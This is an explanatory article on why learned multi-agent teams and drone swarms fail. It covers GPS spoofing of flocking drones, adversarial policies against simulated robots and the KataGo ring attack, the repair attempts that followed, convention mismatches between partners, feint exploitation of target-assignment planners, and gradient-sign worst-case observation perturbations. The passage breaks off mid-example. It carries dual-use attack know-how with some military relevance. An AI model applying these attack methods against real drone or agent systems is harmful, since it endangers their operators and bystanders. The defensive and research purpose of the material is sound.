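# Why learned multi-agent teams and drone swarms fail under new tactics, false inputs and lost sensors, and what protects them

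## How agent teams and drone swarms coordinate

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that carry out a task together, usually with each aircraft doing most of its own steering. "Multi-agent team" is a more general term for several agents, or programs that choose actions, working in one environment where the result depends on what all of them do. The agents may fly drones, run traffic lights or hold the voltage steady on a power grid. People use or propose drone swarms for delivery, surveillance, search and rescue, and defence against other aircraft.

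The best of these teams now perform very well in simulation. *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (2026) describes a single policy, a rule that turns an agent's observations into actions, that guided drones through obstacle fields with success rates of 96 to 100 per cent, in tests ranging from 10 drones among 10 obstacles to 100 drones among 50. Without retraining, the same policy also flew real quadrotors in woodland where they had no satellite positioning. Results like these hold for the conditions the designers tested. An opponent's new tactic, a falsified input or a dead sensor can still make a team fail, and how it fails depends a good deal on how it coordinates.

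### Trajectories planned in advance

The simplest way to keep drones apart is to work out every flight path before takeoff. A central computer calculates a path through space and time for each drone to follow, so that no two paths meet. Drone shows use this method. In June 2026, a display in China put 33,615 drones in the air at once (Udinmwen, 2026, *China’s latest drone spectacle transformed the night sky*). The organisers said the picture covered about 148,561 square metres, according to PCWPlus' *33 ezer drónból rajzolt óriáspandát az égre Kína*. That is roughly 4.4 square metres per drone if every drone was part of the picture.

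The size of a drone display is little evidence of coordination in flight. *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues, 2023) points out that the largest displays of its day, with more than 5,000 drones, followed a fixed program and could not resolve conflicts in real time. If one drone drifts off its path, its neighbours carry on along theirs.

A central computer can also replan paths during the flight, but this scales badly. Finding paths that do not overlap is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The drones also need a dependable link to the computer throughout the flight, and if the computer fails, they all lose their guidance. The largest swarm under real-time central control that Balázs and colleagues knew of had 20 miniature drones. It flew indoors, where motion-capture cameras tracked each drone's position.

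### Flocking rules

In flocking, the drones make the decisions themselves. The idea goes back to rules for collective motion that Reynolds published in 1987. *Learning Vision-based Cohesive Flight in Drone Swarms* (2018) traces its early outdoor use to a group of ten fixed-wing drones in 2011. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) describes the first decentralised flock of multicopters, with up to 10 aircraft. The Budapest group behind it reached 30 drones by 2018 and 52 by 2020.

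Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, break the method into a loop of four steps, which every drone repeats throughout the flight:

1. It reads its sensors to estimate its own position and velocity.
2. It sends these to the other drones and receives theirs.
3. It computes the differences, chiefly the distance and relative velocity between itself and each neighbour.
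4. It turns those differences into a set of small velocity commands, one for each aim, and flies their sum.

For drone $i$ the sum is

$$\mathbf{v}_i = \mathbf{v}_i^{\text{goal}} + \mathbf{v}_i^{\text{avoid}} + \mathbf{v}_i^{\text{formation}}.$$

The goal term points towards the destination. The avoidance term points away from neighbours and obstacles that are too close, and the formation term points towards neighbours that are too far away.

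Each term can be simple. In the traffic system of Balázs and colleagues, a neighbour at distance $d$ inside a radius $R_0$ adds a push of size $p(R_0 - d)$, where $p$ is a constant set by the designer. With illustrative values of 10 metres for $R_0$ and 0.5 per second for $p$, a neighbour 6 metres away adds 2 metres per second, one at 9 metres adds 0.5, and one at 12 metres adds nothing. The system also tilts the direction of the push slightly, so that drones slip past one another instead of pushing each other back from their destinations.

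The terms can conflict, and the designer has to settle the conflicts beforehand by tuning constants like $p$. Tuning works for the situations the designer had in mind. In one five-drone simulation by Yao and colleagues, GPS spoofing pushed one drone off course. The formation term then pulled a second drone towards it more strongly than the avoidance term pushed the second drone away from an obstacle, and the second drone hit the obstacle. The arithmetic was correct at every step, but it didn't include a check on whether the positions were true.

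### Policies learned by trial and error

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) replaces the hand-written rules. The agents act, receive a reward that depends on what all of them did, and adjust their policies to earn more. The standard model for a team with a common aim is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, writes it as

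$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle.$$

- $I$ is the set of agents.
- $S$ is the set of states of the world. For a swarm, one state fixes every position, velocity and obstacle.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$.
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, a single number that the whole team shares.
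- $O_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive, and $O$ gives their probabilities.
- $H$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

No agent sees the state itself. Agent $i$ has only its history $h_i$, the record of its own observations and actions so far, and its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. Training looks for the set of policies $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

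$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Agents use their observation history because, as Amato notes, a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one with a memory. But memory makes the search enormous. By Amato's count, an agent has $|A_i|^{|O_i|^H}$ possible deterministic policies. A drone with five moves, ten possible observations and only three steps to fly would have $5^{1000}$ of them, a number with 699 digits, not counting its teammates' policies. Because searching them all is impractical, training samples situations and improves the policy in those that come up. What the policy does in other situations depends on how the neural network generalises.

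Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm can use information that no drone will have in flight, such as the full state or the other agents' actions. Training usually happens in a simulator, where this information is available, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. These methods often use a central critic, a second network that estimates how good a joint action is. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic computes $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ from the state and all agents' actions, while each policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$ gets only that agent's observation. After training, the engineers discard the critic and keep the policies.

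Three algorithms recur in the experiments on robustness:

- QMIX learns scores for each agent's own actions and combines them into a team score that never falls when one agent's score rises, so that each agent can pick its own best action and the team still gets the best joint action by that score.
- MADDPG trains each agent to output an exact continuous command, such as a thrust, with a central critic that takes in the observations and actions of all agents.
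- MAPPO also uses a central critic, and it limits how far a single update can move a policy from its previous version.

Amato adds that MADDPG itself is no longer in wide use, although many later methods kept its central critic.

A decentralised drone team can still depend on a single shared sensor system. In *CrazyMARL* (2025), small quadrotors carry a load on cables. Each runs an identical policy on board, 250 times a second, with no coordinator and no messages between the aircraft. But each one gets the positions of its teammates and the load from a motion-capture system in the room, so that system is a single point of failure for the whole team.

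### Deconfliction and engagement planning

Deconfliction means keeping vehicles from colliding or duplicating each other's tasks. In a civil example, Balázs and colleagues flew 100 drones inside a circle with a radius of 125 metres, each heading to its own destination. Every drone broadcast its position, velocity and destination several times a second and worked out its own path. The researchers acknowledge that the scheme benefits everyone as long as everyone follows the common rules.

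Engagement planning means deciding which vehicle pursues, intercepts or observes which object, and when. If an unidentified aircraft appears near an airport guarded by a few drones, some should go and look at it, and some should perhaps stay back in case another appears. *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a small version of this problem, in which a learned team surrounds a single evading drone. In simulation without obstacles, the team succeeded in every run, taking about 130 steps with two pursuers and 110 with three. The policy also worked outdoors among static obstacles. In the outdoor tests, however, the pursuers did not detect the evader themselves but got its position from a localisation system that the aircraft shared. A real intruder would not share its position, and it would have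 a reason to behave in ways the team had never encountered.

### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is how much performance a team keeps while a disturbance lasts. Resilience is how well it recovers once the disturbance has ended. People often use the words interchangeably, and Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a study of 82,620 experiments, separate them with two formulas. Both start from an uncertainty set $U$, the range of disturbances under consideration. Robustness is

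$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim U}\, \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho_0}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi, u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

In words: draw a disturbance $u$, start the team from an ordinary starting state $s_0$, leave the disturbance on, and average the total reward. For resilience the disturbance has already done its work and stopped at time $t_u$, leaving the world in some state $s_u$:

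$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim U}\, \mathbb{E}_{s_u \sim \rho_u}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_{t_u} = s_u\Big].$$

The innermost expectation no longer includes $u$ because the team now acts undisturbed. Neither number means much unless its $U$ is stated, since it covers only the disturbances in that set. The formula also takes an average, which can look good even when one disturbance in the set is disastrous, so much of the work on robust training aims at the worst case instead.

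Li and colleagues give two examples in which a pair of simulated quadrotors is either resilient or robust, but not both. In the first, the pair was resilient but not robust. Each quadrotor had its own target point, and the experimenters added small errors, designed to hinder the pair, to what both observed. The quadrotors reached roughly the right areas but kept drifting off their targets. When the errors stopped, both flew to their targets without difficulty.

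The second pair of quadrotors shared one target in a field of obstacles. With more and larger obstacles, they still reached it with minor collisions, so the team was fairly robust to that change. Li and colleagues then removed the extra obstacles and started the pair from where the disturbed flight had left it, close to the target. One quadrotor accelerated too hard, overshot and had to turn back, and neither could settle. Li and colleagues attribute this to state aliasing, in which observations resemble ones from training but call for a slightly different response. The policy failed to recover because the starting state was unfamiliar, and disturbances often leave a team in such states.

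### What can go wrong

*SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks on learning agents, distinguishes five routes. An attacker may alter an agent's actions, alter its observations, alter the messages between agents, send malicious messages of its own, or act as another participant in the environment in a way that draws bad responses from the team. The survey also sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows about the agents' policy. A white-box attacker knows the inside of the policy's network, a black-box attacker can only try things and watch what the policy does, and some attacks need no information about the policy.

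Accidents and weather belong on the list too, since a policy has no way of telling malice from bad luck.

| Disturbance | What changes for the team | What an attacker controls | What the attacker knows, by assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| New opponent | The world responds to the team's actions in unfamiliar ways | Only the opponent's own behaviour | Often just how the team responds; sometimes the policy itself |
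| False observation | The policy receives altered inputs | The inputs of one agent or of all, within a set limit | The policy's network, in the strongest attacks; the route, obstacles and control algorithm, in the spoofing model of Yao and colleagues |
| Bad teammate or message | An agent departs from its policy, or its messages are false | One member's actions, its messages, or the traffic between others | Anything from the whole network to nothing |
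| Missing sensor | Part of the input disappears or stops updating | A signal, in the case of jamming; otherwise there is no attacker | Nothing about the policy |
| Changed physical conditions | Wind, weight or obstacles differ from those in training | Usually there is no attacker | Does not apply |

How much an experiment proves depends on the attacks and faults it assumes. In the study by Yao and colleagues, the attacker knows a great deal but can falsify the position of only one drone and cannot read or change the swarm's messages. Li and colleagues test small errors in the inputs of every agent and larger errors in the inputs of a single agent. To simulate a faulty teammate, they let a hostile policy control one agent for the entire run.

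In practice, the rows of the table overlap. A drone with a false position passes it on in its next broadcast, so one aircraft's bad observation reaches its neighbours as a bad message, even though the sender's software is working correctly.

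## Tactics and partners that training never contained

A team with an excellent record can lose badly to an opponent that does something no training opponent did, even if every sensor works and every message is true. New partners cause a similar problem, even when they share the team's goal.

### What a training score measures

Suppose a policy $\pi$ trains against opponents $\mu$ from some collection $D$. Its training score is an average over that collection,

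$$\bar{u}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim D}\big[u(\pi, \mu)\big],$$

where $u(\pi,\mu)$ is the expected result of a game between the two. Like the robustness average, this covers only what is in the collection, and it puts no limit on how badly the policy might do against any other opponent.

The situations that come up in training depend on how both sides play, so a different opponent can steer the game into situations the agent has never seen. In self-play, the usual way to train for competitive games, the agent plays against copies of itself, so its own habits determine which situations it sees. This can also lock in mistakes, because an agent that wrongly rates a line of play as hopeless stops choosing it and never gets the experience that would correct the rating.

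Self-play can still produce very strong players. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites Zhou and Riis's distinction between "champions", which beat the opponents they meet, and "experts", which play correctly everywhere. It also cites Trudeau and Bowling's finding that games starting from the opening position give weak training on important positions deep in the game.

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), for years the standard test of cooperative MARL, a learned team fights a fixed opponent, the game's built-in computer player. Each map used to start the same units in the same places. In 2022, Ellis and colleagues trained agents that received almost no information except the current time step. On some maps these agents still won a good share of their battles, because a memorised sequence of moves was enough. A high score on those maps therefore did not show that a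 team was responding to its enemy. Its replacement, SMACv2, randomises starting positions and unit types so that agents have to use what they observe.

Exploitability measures the worst case instead of the average. It applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a value $v^*$ for each player, the result when both play a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. As *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it, the exploitability of a strategy is the amount that a best-responding opponent wins beyond its game value:

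$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \max_{\nu} u_{\text{opp}}(\pi, \nu) - v^*_{\text{opp}}.$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the value is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses a point every game to an opponent who always chooses paper, so the exploitability is 1. A player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each loses an average of $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ points per game to the same opponent. Choosing all three equally often has an exploitability of 0, but it only breaks even on average against a player who always chooses rock, while always choosing paper would win every game.

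Nobody can compute the most an opponent could win against a policy in a large game. Researchers can train an attacker against the frozen policy, and the amount it wins is a lower bound on that maximum. If the attacker fails, the policy may be robust, or the training may have missed a strategy that beats it.

### Simulated robots and an opponent that lies down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tried this on simulated robots. The victims were existing policies for two-player contests, including a penalty shootout, sumo wrestling and a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. They had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, which was meant to make them robust.

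The attacker could not alter the victim's inputs or look inside its network. It could only control the other robot and watch how the victim responded. Because the victim's policy $\pi_v$ no longer changed, the attacker could treat it as part of the environment:

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s).$$

Here $a_\alpha$ is the attacker's action, $a_v$ is the victim's, and $T$ gives the next state. This turns the contest into an ordinary single-agent learning problem. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training, and rewarded it only for winning.

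In the runner-and-blocker game, a normal blocker won 47 per cent of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86 per cent. It lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing its observation of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. This raised a normal blocker's win rate from 47 to 78 per cent, but the blinded runner won 99 per cent of games against the adversarial blocker. The runner had been losing to the adversarial blocker because of how it responded to the blocker's posture, even though it observed that posture accurately.

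The attacker had to search for postures that disrupted this particular runner. Strange behaviour alone was not enough, since a blocker that moved at random or lay lifeless won less than 1 per cent of these games. In sumo between human-shaped robots, where falling means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games, but against the other two victims the attacker did worse than normal opponents. It did much worse still with four-legged robots, whose joint positions give the attacker 15 numbers to vary instead of 24.

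That last result is somewhat reassuring about drones. If a drone observes only one intruder's position and velocity, the intruder can manipulate just six numbers in the drone's input. With camera images or a group of intruders, attackers could manipulate many more.

Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the original had. The new attacker won by physically tripping the runner, which suggests that retraining had made the runner somewhat harder to confuse and forced the attacker to win in a more ordinary way.

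### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The robots in those contests were not very good, so perhaps their weaknesses would have disappeared with more skill. Go allowed a test of this, because KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play and is far better than any human. The top-ranked professional Shin Jin-seo beat it two games to one in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start and the program had to move within 20 seconds, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

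In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. KataGo chooses moves by combining the network's output with a search through possible continuations, so the attackers used the same network in their own search to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

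The first attacker was trained with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules in use. To test whether the result was just a quirk of those rules, Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, and ran the attack again.

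The second attacker found a real weakness in KataGo's play. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker leads KataGo into building a ring-shaped group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, enough for KataGo to play well above the level of the best humans, and 72 per cent when KataGo searched 10 million.

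Human amateurs easily beat this attacker, although it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. The ring attack also worked on other Go programs that the attacker had never trained against, and human experts learned to carry it out themselves. A drone team chosen for its record against strong opponents may likewise lose to a weak one.

### Attempts to repair the Go programs

Go should be an easy place to fix such a weakness, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and people can explain the ring trap to a beginner. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three repairs.

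KataGo's developers had already begun one repair in December 2022, by starting a small share of the self-play games from ring positions, at first 0.08 per cent and later a few tenths of a per cent. The resulting program defended well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues tried another repair, alternating between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, with 18 per cent of the defender's training games against the latest attacker. To test whether the fault lay in KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might miss a large ring, they also trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

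They then trained new attackers against each repaired program. The table shows their results, except the 27 per cent figure, which comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024).

| Repaired program | New attack | Positions the program searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
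| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on more positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

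In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gave away two stones to set up the recapture of one, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade the recapture.

The repairs helped. After nine rounds, the defender usually beat every earlier attacker, and the separately trained attacker almost never won once the program searched more deeply. But each defender had learned to handle only particular rings. The number of possible positions is enormous because rings can vary in size, in the stones inside them and in the spaces around them. An attacker that has found one winning version gains nothing by looking for others, so in nine rounds the defender trained against only a small, haphazard sample of possible rings.

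Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and they think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program fully. The obstacle is the computing needed to collect them. Across the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. I put more weight on the new attackers' success than on this hope, but the two are compatible.

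Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) later combined the two kinds of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* by alternating convolutional and transformer layers. They tested the result on 24 openings that already contained a ring, with 30 games from each. The original ring attacker won 23.91 per cent of games against the mixed network and 70.44 per cent against a purely convolutional one, a large improvement in recognising rings. However, they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, which is the test that the other repairs failed. Both networks had also learned from a million human games, so the experiment does not show how the design would perform after self-play.

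*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a similar back-and-forth in robots, over eight generations of attack and defence on the software of a simulated car and a simulated walking humanoid. New attacks defeated earlier defences, countermeasures restored some protection, and in the fifth and sixth generations attacks began to target the new defence itself. Some failures remained after the eighth generation. The study had only one run for each robot, so it shows that this pattern can occur but not how often.

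### Conventions between partners

Unlike an opponent, which looks for situations where a policy is weak, an unfamiliar partner may cause difficulty while trying to cooperate because it has learned another way of doing things.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If both choose the same lever, they earn 1 point for any of nine identical levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1 point every time. Agents from separate training runs have no reason to settle on the same one, so they match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. An agent paired with a stranger does best to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both players can single out.

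Ordinary self-play for a team looks for the pair of policies with the highest joint reward $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play changes the objective to

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big].$$

$\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, the ways to relabel states, observations and actions that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine identical levers is a symmetry. During training, the algorithm reshuffles the labels separately for each agent, so if an agent relies on "the third lever", its partner pulls a different one. The 0.9 lever is unchanged by every reshuffling. In the experiment, agents trained this way earned 0.9 points both with each other and with agents from other runs. Self-play agents earned 1 point in training but failed completely with agents from other runs.

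Real conventions are harder to spot. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other a limited number of hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a pair who use the hint "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card". This works well until a new partner takes the hint to mean that the card is blue. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), 30 self-play runs of a miniature Hanabi produced agents with different conventions, and these agents miscoordinated when they played each other.

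Carroll and colleagues found the same pattern in 2019 with a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Agents that had trained together scored highly with each other but much worse with people, who moved through the kitchen differently from the agents' training partners. Agents that trained with a model of human play did better with people.

Drones also need shared conventions. Two aircraft approaching head-on pass safely if both veer to their own right or both veer to their own left. The two options are symmetric, so separate training runs can settle on either. If one fleet has learned "right" and another "left", each avoids collisions among its own aircraft, but when aircraft from the two fleets meet, both move to the same side and stay on a collision course. A rule based on height can avoid this, because "the higher aircraft climbs and the lower one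 descends" means the same thing to both fleets, provided the heights differ clearly.

Other-Play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this requirement by training a series of agents, each of which learns to play with the one below it. It reports competitive results with unfamiliar partners, including a bot that imitates human play. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that agents taught to avoid special conventions fail with partners who use them. If a partner's convention is known, it is better for the agents to learn it. Operators who share airspace can agree on a passing rule in advance and train every fleet on it, which is simpler than relying on their policies to arrive at one.

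### Feints and reassignments

An opponent can also take advantage of a planner whose every decision is correct. Suppose two patrol drones, A and B, have to get a close look at two unidentified aircraft, 1 and 2. The planner estimates how many minutes each drone needs to reach each aircraft:

| | Aircraft 1 | Aircraft 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 7 |
| Drone B | 6 | 5 |

Sending A to 1 and B to 2 costs $4 + 5 = 9$. The other assignment costs $7 + 6 = 13$, so the planner picks the first. Then both aircraft change course, and the estimates become:

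| | Aircraft 1 | Aircraft 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 8 | 5 |
| Drone B | 5 | 8 |

Now the original assignment costs 16 and the other costs 10, so the planner swaps the targets and both drones turn round. If the aircraft then resume their old courses, the planner swaps again. It chooses the lowest-cost assignment every time, but the drones spend the flight turning because the calculation treats each moment as a new problem and leaves out the cost of changing plans.

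Suppose each swap wastes 2 minutes in total. If the change of course is real, swapping takes $10 + 2 = 12$ minutes, against 16 for keeping the plan. If it is a feint and the aircraft soon turn back, keeping the plan takes 9 minutes, while swapping and swapping back takes $9 + 2 + 2 = 13$.

| | Change is real | Change is a feint |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan | 16 | 9 |
| Swap | 12 | 13 |

If $q$ is the probability that the change is real, the average loss is $9 + 7q$ for keeping the plan and $13 - q$ for swapping. These losses are equal at $q = 0.5$, so the planner should swap only if it thinks the change is more likely real than not. But the other side controls $q$ and can choose it after learning how the planner usually responds.

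This makes the example a small zero-sum game, assuming that the aircraft try to cause as much delay as possible. The planner's safest strategy is to swap at random with probability 7/8, which takes 12.5 minutes on average whatever the aircraft do. Always keeping the plan can take 16 minutes, so its exploitability is 3.5. Always swapping can take 13 minutes, so its exploitability is 0.5. That figure is for a single change, but the aircraft can repeat the feint, adding 4 minutes each time. After three feints, a planner that always swaps has taken 21 minutes, more than the 16-minute worst case for never swapping.

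A commitment rule limits this waste. The planner might hold each assignment for a minimum time, or swap only when the saving exceeds a set margin. With a margin of 7 minutes, the feint above would have no effect, because it offers a saving of only 6. But when the change is real, the drones take 16 minutes instead of 12. An opponent can also work out a fixed margin and keep every change just below it. A minimum holding time is similarly exploitable, because the planner cannot respond to anything during that period. Feints use up the opponent's time and fuel, which limits how many it can make.

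A learned planner may have no such rule. If the evaders in its training always flew towards their goals, swapping at once was the right response every time, so the planner would not have learned to wait longer.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* discusses the restricted Nash response, which Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007. It is a compromise between trusting a prediction and guarding against everything. The planner prepares for an opponent that follows the predicted behaviour with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as it likes. At $p = 1$ the planner takes full advantage of the prediction but has no protection if it is wrong, while at $p = 0$ it ignores the prediction and plays safe. In the patrol example, $p$ could start low and rise as the planner sees more of how the aircraft behave, though an opponent could behave predictably for a while to raise it.

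### Training against a varied population

The usual remedy is to train teams with many different opponents and partners. If teams fail in situations that training never reached, more variety should cover more of those situations.

Training against many opponents may give little protection from new tactics if those opponents behave alike. The simulated robots of Gleave and colleagues had trained against many old versions of their opponents and still lost to a blocker lying on the floor. Old versions of one policy behave in mostly the same ways. The nine rounds of Go training also lacked variety, since every attacker used some kind of ring.

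More deliberate variety in training opponents helps, at least in simple settings. In 2022, Czempin and Gleave trained policies against populations of opponents in two small simulated games and then trained new attackers against them. The attackers needed more training to beat these policies than to beat ordinary self-play policies, and larger populations gave more protection. This made successful attacks harder to train but did not rule them out, and both games were much simpler than a contest between drone teams. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) found that victims retrained against a stronger kind of attacker also resisted attackers from other algorithms. By contrast, Standen and colleagues' survey describes adversarial retraining in reinforcement learning as protection against only the specific attack it uses.

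The evidence for unfamiliar partners is more encouraging. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues trained an Overcooked agent with a group of independently trained partners, including early, unskilled versions of each. The agent used no human data in training, yet it scored higher with human partners than agents trained by ordinary self-play. Human partners are unfamiliar but don't look for the agent's weaknesses, so training with partners that have a reasonable range of habits may be enough.

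Varied surroundings matter too, because a tactic may work only in certain places. An evader that is easy to follow in the open may be very hard to follow among buildings. MAESTRO, one of the methods in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), therefore chooses the environment and the other player together during training. The same work describes MADRID, which searches for situations where a trained multi-agent policy fails. MADRID does not have to train an attacker, so it could reduce the computation that limited the Go defences.

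Training against a wider range of opponents can make a policy somewhat worse against ordinary ones. Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against a mixture of the adversarial blocker and a normal one, and the normal blocker's win rate rose from just under half to 57 per cent. When they used the adversarial blocker alone, the runner lost its ability to play against a normal one. A drone team trained against every trick its designers can think of may likewise become slower or more cautious in ordinary traffic, which makes up most of its work, so its designers need to measure how it performs both there and under attack.

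## How a small false observation can defeat a whole team

The simulated runner that lost to a contorted blocker observed the blocker accurately but responded badly. An agent can also fail because its observation is wrong. The error can be small and affect only one member of the team. The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a single agent.

### The most damaging small error

An agent receives $n$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, such as distances and speeds, and computes a score $V(x)$ from them. Suppose each number may be wrong by an amount $\delta_i$, no larger than $\kappa_i$ in either direction. For small errors, the score changes by roughly the sum of each error times the score's slope in that input:

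$$V(x+\delta) \approx V(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each error appears in only one term, so the lowest score comes from making every term as negative as possible. Where the slope is positive, the worst error lowers the input by the full $\kappa_i$. Where the slope is negative, it raises the input by $\kappa_i$. In symbols,

$$\delta_i^{*} = -\kappa_i\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i), \qquad \text{loss} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa_i\,|g_i|.$$

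*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to train drones to keep apart. It also shows that the estimate differs from the true worst case by at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\sum_i \kappa_i^2$, where $L$ limits how quickly the slopes change. Halving every $\kappa_i$ halves the estimated loss but quarters this bound, so the formula works best for small observation errors.

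The slopes at the starting point are a poor guide to larger errors. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) found that computed errors did the most harm to one team at a limit of about 0.06 per input, and that raising the limit did not always increase the harm. The true worst case cannot become milder when the limit rises, so the calculation must sometimes have missed it.

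An agent that picks the highest-scoring action changes its behaviour only when a different action comes out on top, so the number to watch is the gap between two scores. Suppose a drone scores "turn left" at 1.00 and "turn right" at 0.95. It has 96 inputs, each running from −1 to 1, and the gap has a slope of 0.01 in every one of them. Lowering every input by 0.1 shrinks the gap by

$$96 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.096.$$

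The gap falls from 0.05 to −0.046, and the drone turns right. No input moves by more than 5 per cent of its range, and each changes the gap by only 0.001. Checking the inputs one at a time would reveal little wrong.

A wrong choice may do little harm. If the original scores were accurate, this drone loses only 0.05 by turning right. The loss grows if the drone keeps choosing wrongly, or if other drones' actions depended on it turning left.

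### Why one agent's mistake costs the team more

Suppose two drones carry a beam. The team earns 10 points if both lift and nothing if both wait, but if only one lifts, the beam tips and the team loses 20. In training, each drone's partner nearly always lifted when the beam was ready, so each drone learned to lift too.

Now a false altitude reading makes the first drone wait. The second drone has correct observations and a sound policy that relies on its partner lifting, so it lifts, and the result drops from 10 to −20. If it had waited too, the result would have been 0. Of the 30 points lost, 10 come from the first drone's mistake and 20 from the second drone lifting alone.

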